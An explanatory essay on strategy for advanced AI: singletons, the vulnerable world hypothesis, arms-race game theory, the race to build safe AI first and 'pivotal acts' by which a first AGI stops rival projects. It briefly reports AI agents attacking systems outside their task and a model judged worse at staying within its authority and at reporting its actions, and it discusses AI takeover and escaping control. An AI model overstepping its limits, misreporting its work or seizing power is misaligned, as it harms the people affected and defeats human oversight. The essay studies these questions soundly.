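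- Surveillance, lie detection, better communications and AI could make a singleton easier to create, although encryption could make it harder.
- Whoever gains a decisive lead in AI or another powerful technology could stop everyone else from catching up.
- Support for a singleton could grow if the world really needs one and the problems become more obvious. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

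Only the fourth reason has the form of an only-solution argument, and Bostrom supplies a mechanism for it, in which frightened people deliberately pursue a singleton. He adds that "enlightened resistance" might keep a singleton from forming if its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. His historical examples are weak support, because neither the League nor the United Nations gained authority over the great powers, even after Hiroshima. The first reason is open to the same doubt as Wendt's count of political communities, since the number of states rose when empires broke up. Under the third, a company with a decisive lead could take over the world whether or not the world needed a ruler.

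The hypothesis has no deadline, so only the extinction of intelligent life from Earth would clearly refute it.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

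- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Black balls come in several kinds, and they call for different protection.

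| Danger | Bostrom's example | What might prevent the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Very effective policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | Nuclear forces that a surprise attack could wipe out | Strong global governance |
| Many people each do a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance that makes every state regulate |
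| A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution, if it reveals the flaw in time |

Bostrom then considers four ways out. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones makes sense, but may only delay the danger. Changing people's motives would do little against dangers of the first kind. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might cut this risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many people a new weapon would let one person kill, from a million to everyone alive, and over most of that range, halving the number of attackers would not change whether civilization survived.

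That leaves preventive policing and global governance. He illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person, it would cost less than 1% of world output a year.

The exclusivity premise here is about a *general* ability to survive whatever people invent. More limited measures may be enough against a particular danger. Bostrom himself suggests background checks in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own DNA synthesis machine. Oriti's warning about defining a problem so that only one solution qualifies applies here, because very few arrangements protect against every conceivable black ball, but many might protect against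 the five most likely ones. The governance Bostrom describes is also narrower than a full singleton. It has to settle only those disputes that would otherwise devastate civilization, and a single dominant superpower could provide it.

He regards the hypothesis as "an open question", although he thinks it unreasonable to be "at all confident" that it is false. He also gives "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger policing and governance. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) was more skeptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the paper, he doubted that technology is making such disasters easier to cause and stressed the dangers of relying too heavily on government.

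### How much of the inevitability is Bostrom's

Some retellings drop Bostrom's qualifications. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a reference page on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, gives the hypothesis and the reasons for it but leaves out both "open question" and "more likely true than not". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* describes Bostrom as arguing for stronger measures, when he offered one consideration in their favor and declined to weigh it against the others. The blogger Scott Alexander went further in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", writing that the only way to keep competition from grinding down human values is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe". Alexander assumes that competition would have this effect, which Bostrom stated only as a condition. Other writers keep the qualifications. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, for instance, repeats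 that Bostrom considers the question open.

Bostrom himself claims that only a singleton could control evolution, and he does not qualify the claim once its condition is granted. But "more likely true than not" could mean 55%, which is well short of inevitable.

### A coordination failure in numbers

Suppose two countries, A and B, are each developing a powerful AI, and each can be careful or rush. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

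| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by rushing, and the same is true of B. So both rush and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A top-level authority could fine any country that rushes 2 points. A country that rushed against a careful rival would then get 2 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by being careful. If its rival also rushed, it would get −1 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 it would get by being careful. Both countries would therefore be careful, and neither would be fined. The authority is worth having as long as running it takes less than 2 points from each country.

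Several other arrangements can produce the same result:

- *Repeated play.* Each country promises to be careful until the other cheats, and to rush forever afterward. A cheater gains 1 point once and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating doesn't pay if, after each round, there is at least a one-in-three chance of another.
- *Verification.* If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, the chance of another round has to be at least 58%. Faster detection therefore makes cooperation possible in less stable conditions.
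- *Side payments.* Each country guarantees the other 1.5 points for being careful. If both are careful, the payments cancel out and each still gets 3. A country that rushes against a careful rival gets 4 and pays 1.5, which leaves 2.5. A country that stays careful while its rival rushes gets 1.5 instead of 0, which is better than the 1 it would get by rushing too.
- *Binding agreements.* Each country deposits 2 points with a third party and loses them if it rushes. The incentives are the same as under the fine, but the third party only has to judge the case and keep the deposit. It doesn't have to govern anyone.

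All four can fail if one victory ends the game. Suppose rushing could bring permanent domination of the world, worth 1,000 points. There would be no later round in which to punish the winner, and the winner could take back its deposit. Someone would have to stop the attempt before it succeeded, so the case for a single authority is much stronger here than in an ordinary arms race.

Creating the authority is also a coordination problem, but of a different type. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* illustrates it with two people who want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both would rather go together to either concert than go alone, so once they agree, neither has a reason to back out. But each may hold out for their favorite, and they may end up not going together at all. Countries that all want a world authority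 can likewise fail to create one because they disagree over who will run it. The article applies the point to AI systems, which might fail to reach a bargain even if each is faithful to its developer, just as the Cuban missile crisis could have led to a nuclear war that neither government wanted. Developers could avoid this by building one joint system, or by building separate systems that bargain in compatible ways. The second option would remove one source of conflict without putting anyone in charge. Such agreements may also be easier to reach early, while nobody knows whom they would favor.

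### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local takeover

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 debate that centered on whether a single victory could end the competition for good. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself could get so far ahead that it would have the option of becoming a singleton. He reasoned that if technology advances smoothly, nobody can take over. If it advances more steeply, a leader can take over by keeping its discoveries secret, but not if developers share them. If it advances by sudden leaps, one discovery can put a developer in control despite earlier sharing. He believed that AI advances by sudden leaps. An AI indifferent to people might then value trading with them at 10 points and taking everything at 1,000.

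He also found a world without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". Rival powers would waste resources on defense and race to strip the universe, and nothing would stop a sadist from torturing vast numbers of simulated minds. But his considered claim was only that a good future needs, "if not a singleton", at least some stable rules that hold everywhere.

Hanson found the speed hardest to believe. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI went from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, which was far out of line with past growth and with what most AI researchers had told Hanson. Hanson gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and early forms of hypertext in the 1960s and used its tools to build better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over anything, because useful tools also depend on thousands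 of small insights from many people. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did too little to increase the team's ability to make further improvements.

Hanson's other objection was that talk of winner-take-all technology can be self-fulfilling. If enough people believe they are in a total war, they are in one, and a project that announces its AI will take over the world invites attack. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing the technology, and that writing a computer program is not an act of war. They disagreed less than their tone suggests. Hanson didn't think a singleton was obviously undesirable, and said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if the factual assumptions were right.

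AI has since advanced over years and in several competing companies, which is closer to what Hanson described. That doesn't rule out one company suddenly pulling far ahead later, once AI systems can do most of the research themselves.

### Whether one project would come to dominate

Recent work is divided on this. It often uses the term "decisive strategic advantage", which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely, and concludes that whether it is technically possible "remains deeply uncertain". Foreign governments may still fear it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that a decisive lead could take world politics "from anarchy to hierarchy", but points out that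 at most one party can win, and it might not be the United States. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that if the United States were clearly pulling away, China might use force while it still could. These are versions of Hanson's worry, since belief in a winner-take-all race could start a war even if the belief is mistaken.

The economic evidence suggests that several winners are more likely than one. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes the view that early leads fade as rivals invest and imitate, but notes that AGI may differ from past technologies in ways that let a leader keep its advantage. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported that many in the industry were betting on more than one laboratory to succeed. Chatham House, a British think tank, expects a fragmented industry that one or two actors would find hard to dominate. But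 these reports are mostly about markets, and having several profitable companies today doesn't rule out a decisive breakthrough by one of them later.

Other researchers worry that AI could concentrate power without anyone intending to create a world order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that almost all power could end up with one country, one company or even one person, through automated armies, faster economic growth or the early capture of scarce resources. In *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours expects such concentration to reinforce itself, because those in power could use AI to stay there, and gives this as a reason the harm could last very long. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought thinks it could happen without a coup if a small group with vast numbers of AI workers could bypass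 the usual checks and balances.

This literature makes Bostrom's hypothesis more plausible but weakens the argument that a singleton is inevitable because it is the only solution to coordination failures. The singleton described in this literature would form because somebody was able to seize power, not because the world needed to coordinate. Such a ruler could solve everyone's coordination problems but might not want to.

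### Decay, accidents and tyranny

A single authority can also fall apart from within. Its officials and factions may face the same payoffs as the two countries in the table. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overturns the existing government, so a state that won the AI race might not stay stable. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to prevent internal challenges, and suggests that surveillance and mind control might let it last forever. The Roman and British empires broke up, but they are a limited guide because they had outside rivals and far weaker means of control. Surveillance and mind control that kept a good authority from decaying would also keep a bad one in power.

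Some threats would remain under any authority. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) argues that no agency could survive the heat death of the universe, so nothing can prevent *every* threat to itself, as Bostrom's definition requires. The objection to the wording is fair, but Bostrom could meet it by limiting the definition to threats from other agents. Accidents are a more practical worry. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged one of the ingredients. A world authority could make the same kind of mistake with a more dangerous technology. Bostrom's category of hidden flaws covers these cases, in which everyone mistakenly agrees to go ahead.

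The most serious objection is that a single world authority could become a permanent tyranny. When one country adopts a ruinous system, Bostrom notes, its people can leave, its neighbors can overtake it, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. None of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton. One commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* preferred rival powers "and lots of incidental casualties", arguing that a tyrant would eventually capture any central authority and freedom would never recover. Another replied that a singleton can dissolve itself, whereas nobody could call back self-copying colonizers spreading through space.

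Whether a world authority is worth creating depends on how likely it is to become a tyranny and how bad that tyranny would be. In the table, each country gets 1 point without an authority. Suppose that a good authority brings 3 points and a tyranny brings −10. Creating the authority is then worthwhile only if the chance of tyranny is below about 15%. If tyranny counts as −100 instead, the chance has to be below about 2%.

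### Governing without a single authority

The remaining alternative is to let many parties restrain one another. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how different groups in society could check each other's power as AI becomes more capable, and treats regulation as a way to correct imbalances among them. Whether this could replace a top-level authority depends on how well the parties can detect violations and whether they benefit from punishing violators.

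Commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued over both points, using his example of a sadist who tortures simulated minds in a remote solar system. One proposed that a hundred neighbors could threaten the sadist with giant lasers. Yudkowsky asked how the neighbors would know about the torture, since nobody can see suffering from outside. The commenter answered that a healthy society can require its members to show roughly what they use their resources for. Another reader objected that punishing someone uses up resources, so competition would favor those who left the punishing to others. The reply was that the neighbors could divide what they seized among themselves.

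These answers work best when no party is much stronger than the rest. If one party could defeat all the others, their threats would do little to deter it. If dangerous AI became cheap enough for anyone to use, there might be too many parties to watch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says of access to AI, whether held by a few organizations or very many, that "neither pattern is automatically safe."

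## Building safe AI first because someone will build it anyway

If no authority can restrain every AI project, a careful developer may decide that the best it can do is finish first. This reasoning starts with a forecast that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does. It adds an exclusivity premise, that the only protection is for careful people to build superintelligence before careless people do. Together, the two claims support the conclusion that careful people should join the race. The forecast also makes the exclusivity premise look stronger than it is, because anyone who accepts the forecast has already dismissed delaying or forgoing the technology.

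### The plan to build Friendly AI

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Its mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The founders were in a hurry at first because they assumed that a mind smarter than any person's would also be more moral. By about 2003 they had dropped that assumption, and Friendly AI came to mean a superintelligence deliberately designed to have humane goals. They still meant to build one. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to do it and that his institute was that someone.

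MIRI's plan became less definite over time. In 2013 it changed its bylaws so that it would build such an AI only "as necessary", and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI then, hoped building one would not be necessary. MIRI later considered a more limited AI that would stop other projects, and since 2023 it has campaigned for an international halt.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that the plan was a bad one even given what people knew at the time. Dai, who had been making this case since 2004, gives five reasons, none of which depends on alignment being technically hard:

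- The team was relying on its own controversial philosophy of ethics.
- A small group could not find every hidden flaw, so it would either never dare to switch the AI on or do so recklessly.
- Success would have given a few people power over the world.
- Most of the world would not have agreed to this.
- The plan encouraged others to join the race and made it harder for calls to stop to get attention.

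On the second point, Dai compares the problem to cryptography. Some published proofs that an encryption method was secure turned out years later to rest on a false assumption, even though a whole profession had good reason to look for mistakes. A small team working quickly and in secret would have had much less protection against its own errors.

The plan's supporters weighed alternatives. Dai favored enhancing human intelligence first. Cloning or embryo selection might produce many people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann. These people could work on Friendly AI once they grew up, and others would try to delay all major AI projects until then. Yudkowsky considered enhancement and rejected it, though without much confidence. One participant in the 2025 discussion recalls telling people in recent years that enhancement needed money and talent. They replied that MIRI was surely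 working on it, but MIRI wasn't, and hardly anyone else was.

Participants still disagree about the choice. One commenter who reread the old debates now thinks strategies like enhancement look much better. Another, who entered the field around 2011, remembers believing that nobody could stop AI research from accelerating, but no longer knows the reason for that belief. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he is partly playing devil's advocate, doubts that enhancement would have helped. Most of today's geniuses don't work on AI safety, so he expects that having more geniuses would speed up both dangerous and protective research and bring the same result sooner.

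Byrnes also fairly points out that the plan's defenders already thought it was very bad but thought every other plan was worse, so a critic has to name a better one. Dai would pause or slow AI development and use the time to think. Byrnes agrees that delay is worth attempting, but says that "ultimately someone is going to build it". Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether that forecast is true.

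### How companies and governments took up the argument

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai concludes that the Friendly AI plan helped start the race it was meant to win. Byrnes thinks the talks and introductions may have helped start the race, but that the plan itself didn't, since DeepMind's founders probably didn't expect MIRI to succeed in building anything.

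The argument appears openly in OpenAI's origins. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Its 2018 charter promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A company should do this if its only aim is for a careful developer to build AGI first.

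Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), denies that its strategy is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. But he admits that this approach works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both.

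A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argues that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI and 60% when anyone else does, it would be a mistake for Anthropic to stop alone. This assumes that Anthropic's participation doesn't change those odds. If joining the race gives Anthropic an even chance of finishing first, the chance of a good outcome is 70%, compared with 60% if it stays out. But if its participation makes everyone hurry, and this lowers each developer's chance of success by ten points, the overall chance falls to 60%, the same as if Anthropic had stayed out.

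One version of the argument is that democracies have to stay ahead of rival authoritarian states. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* treats a victory for the "good guys" as only second-best. Alexander also doubts that it matters much who wins if the AI is aligned, because a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to oppress people. His reasoning is too optimistic, since rulers also oppress people out of ideology or cruelty.

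Yudkowsky now rejects the argument. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that the builder's good intentions don't matter because nobody understands AI systems well enough to control their goals.

Building first protects people from a misaligned AI only if alignment is hard enough that a careless team would fail, but easy enough that a careful team can succeed while racing. If it is easier than that, the careless team would succeed too, although it might misuse its power. If it is harder, the careful team would cause the disaster itself.

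### Is superintelligence coming whatever anyone does?

Profit and rivalry between states are two reasons to think someone will build advanced AI anyway. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic has told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that gives up that market leaves it to competitors, and investors can move their money to a company that doesn't. States compete because AI is useful for war, espionage and economic growth, so a government that holds back has to trust that its enemies are doing the same.

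The third reason is falling costs. Suppose the cost of developing a given AI system falls by two-thirds every year. A system that costs $10 billion today would then cost about $40 million in five years, and many more governments, companies and wealthy individuals could afford it. Byrnes goes further, arguing that superintelligence will need good ideas but not much computing power. If he is right, a group with modest funds could eventually build it, even if every large company stopped trying.

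Borretti replies that the profits would be worthless to people who had lost control of the AI. That is a good reason not to want superintelligence, but it won't restrain a developer who doubts the danger. On rivalry, he argues that if Americans can understand why building superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can the Chinese, and that neither side has an interest in destroying itself. This argument depends on the two governments agreeing about the danger, and they may not.

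His reply on costs is the most persuasive. He says that only two companies, in the same city, are really pushing the frontier, and that each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. The same few researchers keep moving between the leading companies, and the companies adopt the same methods in the same order. An activity that so few people can do should be easier to regulate. By contrast, even a country as poor as North Korea has built nuclear weapons.

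Borretti's reply is strong against the claim that superintelligence will arrive within five or ten years whatever governments do. It is weaker over longer periods, because catching up with the frontier is much cheaper than advancing it. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so stopping only the leaders might gain about a year. Borretti's further claim that AI companies have little political power to oppose regulation is doubtful. In 2025 technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political group with more than $100 million to fight strict AI rules.

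### Technologies that people have held back

Borretti also argues that societies have already given up valuable technologies, and his main example is nuclear power. He exaggerates when he calls it effectively illegal everywhere, since reactors produce about 9% of the world's electricity and China is building many more. The example shows that rich countries can hold back a profitable technology for decades, but also that others may go ahead with it.

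*Let's think about slowing down AI*, a broader 2022 survey by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies whose progress people have slowed, including fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades, although the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had written safety rules. Grace finds human genetic engineering especially striking because it might make a country more competitive, yet governments have hardly pursued it, even without an explicit agreement among them. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

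These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is useful and possible, but the comparison with AI has several weaknesses. Most of the technologies on the list offered no quick advantage over a rival. A genetically enhanced child would take twenty years to become a scientist, while a better AI model can bring in money within weeks. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, argued in 2025 that efforts to hold back a technology fail when it promises quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. The history of biological weapons partly supports their argument, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran a huge program to develop them.

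The list also leaves out failed attempts at restraint, so it can't show how often restraint works. In the 1990s, for example, the United States tried to limit exports of strong encryption software, but it had largely given up by 2000.

Another objection, which Grace takes from Scott Alexander, is that pressure from people worried about safety would mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies, leaving the lead to reckless ones. This is a good argument against criticizing only the careful companies. It is less convincing against rules that apply to every company in a country, although foreign rivals would still be free to continue.

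### How expecting a race can cause one

The belief that someone will build superintelligence anyway can be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each train a dangerous new model now or wait until they know how to align it. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A proceeds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies prefer that both wait. But a company that waits while the other proceeds gets nothing, so A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, then waiting is worth 4*p* to A on average, and proceeding is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Waiting is better only if *p* is more than one half.

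If each company thinks there is a 60% chance the other will wait, both wait and get 4. If each puts the chance at 40%, both proceed and get 1, and each can say afterward that it was right about the other. The technology and the companies' preferences are the same in both cases, and only their expectations differ.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between two countries, by contrast, each country did better by rushing whatever the other did, so trust alone could not have stopped the race. Developers' confidence can turn the situation in this table into a Prisoner's Dilemma too. Suppose A becomes sure that it could build superintelligence safely, and so raises the value it places on proceeding while B waits from 3 to 5. A will then proceed even if it is certain that B would wait. A developer can therefore lose its reason to wait by believing that careful people can succeed, as well as by believing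 that others will proceed.

The number of developers also matters. With two, each needs to think it more likely than not that the other will wait. If there are ten, and any one of them proceeding would spoil the result for the rest, each needs to think it more likely than not that all nine others will wait. If each of the nine is 90% likely to wait, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is only 39%. This is another reason why the concentration of AI development matters, and why slowing down may become harder as costs fall.

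Some people in the field already worry about self-fulfilling beliefs. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an older forum post, warns that talking too openly about an arms race could speed it up. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Yet the same essay calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "inevitable", and that belief could also be self-fulfilling if it persuades developers not to wait.

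There is some evidence that people inside the companies would prefer to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. But signing a statement is much easier than giving up a lead, and most of the signatories don't decide when their companies train new models.

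### What companies did in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within the limits of its authority and at reporting what it had done. So a company can hold back a product it expected to sell the following month, despite strong competition. But the cancellation doesn't show that OpenAI slowed its research, since canceling a release doesn't stop work on the next model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

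Anthropic's delay affected development more directly. In September Amodei had argued for slowing the pace, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend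 the delay if necessary.

Competition therefore doesn't make every unilateral delay impossible. Investors didn't seem to punish this one, either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although one morning's trading is weak evidence. We can also infer little from this case about companies that are behind, because Karpf considered Anthropic the leader, and a leader can more easily absorb a six-week delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check.

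The six-week delay may also have little effect, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop better ones, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its results don't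 independently confirm that group's estimates. But if the figures are even roughly right, these measures fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

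No leading company has tried a long pause. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but if the people in charge don't want to pause, the fact that they haven't is not evidence that they couldn't. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. China's response would be a much better test of whether someone will build superintelligence anyway than a six-week delay at one company.

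## Using the first AGI to stop all other projects

Suppose a careful developer builds the first AGI and it is safe. A rival may still finish an unsafe one a few months later. Some people in AI safety have concluded that the first developer would have to use its AGI to stop all other projects, a step they call a pivotal act.

In 2015, Yudkowsky defined a pivotal act as one that would still make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition appeared on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post, the term spread after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and most people seem to have picked it up without reading the definition.

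Yudkowsky made the definition strict to stop researchers from calling their work pivotal just because it might help a little. He compared AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. By this standard, delaying AGI for a few years doesn't count unless someone has a plan for using those years. Running uploaded researchers at high speed might count, but most of the debate has been about stopping other projects by force.

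### The argument for a pivotal act

The argument has two premises:

1. An AGI could kill everyone unless its developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first safe project leaves the others running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI.
3. So the first safe project must use its AGI to stop the others.

Arithmetic supports the second premise. If each later project has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of twenty does so is 64%. The first project's success doesn't lower this risk unless its AGI can protect people from the others.

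MIRI (2017) set out a plan of this kind in a fundraising appeal. MIRI started from a good long-term future and worked backward, asking at each step what was most likely to have led there. Humanity would need a stable period in which to think, and before that it would need to end the "acute risk period" in which AGI might destroy it. Ending the risk would take some powerful new technology, and the most likely way to get one in time was to build an AGI with just enough ability to develop it. MIRI thought no existing project was good enough to do this.

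Reasoning backward from survival can show how people might survive, but it doesn't show that they will. MIRI also didn't claim that its path was the only one, and said in a footnote that less likely paths deserved some resources too. Yudkowsky went further in a 2022 essay, writing that the first developers of AGI "must" carry out a pivotal act. But he expected failure, so even he was prescribing the act rather than predicting it.

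The essay also argues that no gentler act would be enough. Even if the leading developers all agreed to hold back, weaker groups would catch up, because chips are everywhere and methods keep improving. An AI too weak to be dangerous wouldn't stop a careless company from finishing its own AGI six months later. An AI able to stop every such company would need abilities that also made it dangerous. If a weak tool were enough, people could use it today without waiting for better AI. Yudkowsky concluded that nothing is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal. His usual example of a strong act was destroying the world's AI chips. He said he didn't advocate this and meant it only as a rough guide to the power required.

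This argument is better than rejecting options one by one, because its reason applies to a whole class of them. But the power needed to stop a project depends on who is stopping it. A government that has decided a laboratory is dangerous can close it with a court order, so a modest AI that helped to convince governments might stop projects it could never stop by force. Yudkowsky ridiculed one such idea, using a chatbot to improve public debate. He may be right that persuasion would fail, but that is a judgment about politics, and his argument about power doesn't support it.

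### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had criticized the argument earlier that year. He had heard it from dozens of people and had met at least a dozen who were serious about it. When he pressed them, they said that AGI developers should shut down other developers by force because otherwise nobody would.

Critch accepted both premises but denied that the conclusion follows. He changed the wording of the premises only to say that the world, not just the first developer, allows other projects to continue. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other abilities that few people thought possible. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. The premises show that somebody has to stop unsafe projects, but not that the developer has to do it or that doing it requires an AGI.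 Hempel found the same gap in functional explanations, where the fact that a job needs doing doesn't determine what will do it.

Critch agreed that humanity should have a way to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping its developer's control, but he objected to AGI companies planning it.

He also argued that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. Employees change jobs, so rivals will hear of the plan and fear for their property, and perhaps for their physical safety. They will race harder to avoid becoming targets. Inside the company, people who question the plan will look disloyal. A team that has a powerful AI will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them, when they should be checking whether it is safe.

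Fear of this kind could make companies much less willing to wait. In the game where two companies each choose to wait or proceed, waiting was the better choice only for a company that was more than 50% sure the other would wait. If a company that waited alone would also have its equipment destroyed, and so got −2 points instead of 0, it would have to be more than 75% sure.

### One act or many

Two months later, Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, distinguished a pivotal outcome, a change that makes the world much safer, from two ways of reaching it. A pivotal act reaches it through one person, institution or AI, while a pivotal process reaches it through the separate efforts of many. His example was an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with equipment in many countries that could shut down computers running rogue AI. Building it would be a pivotal act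 if one laboratory imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part. Critch thought the process would be safer and more practical, but he didn't predict that it would succeed.

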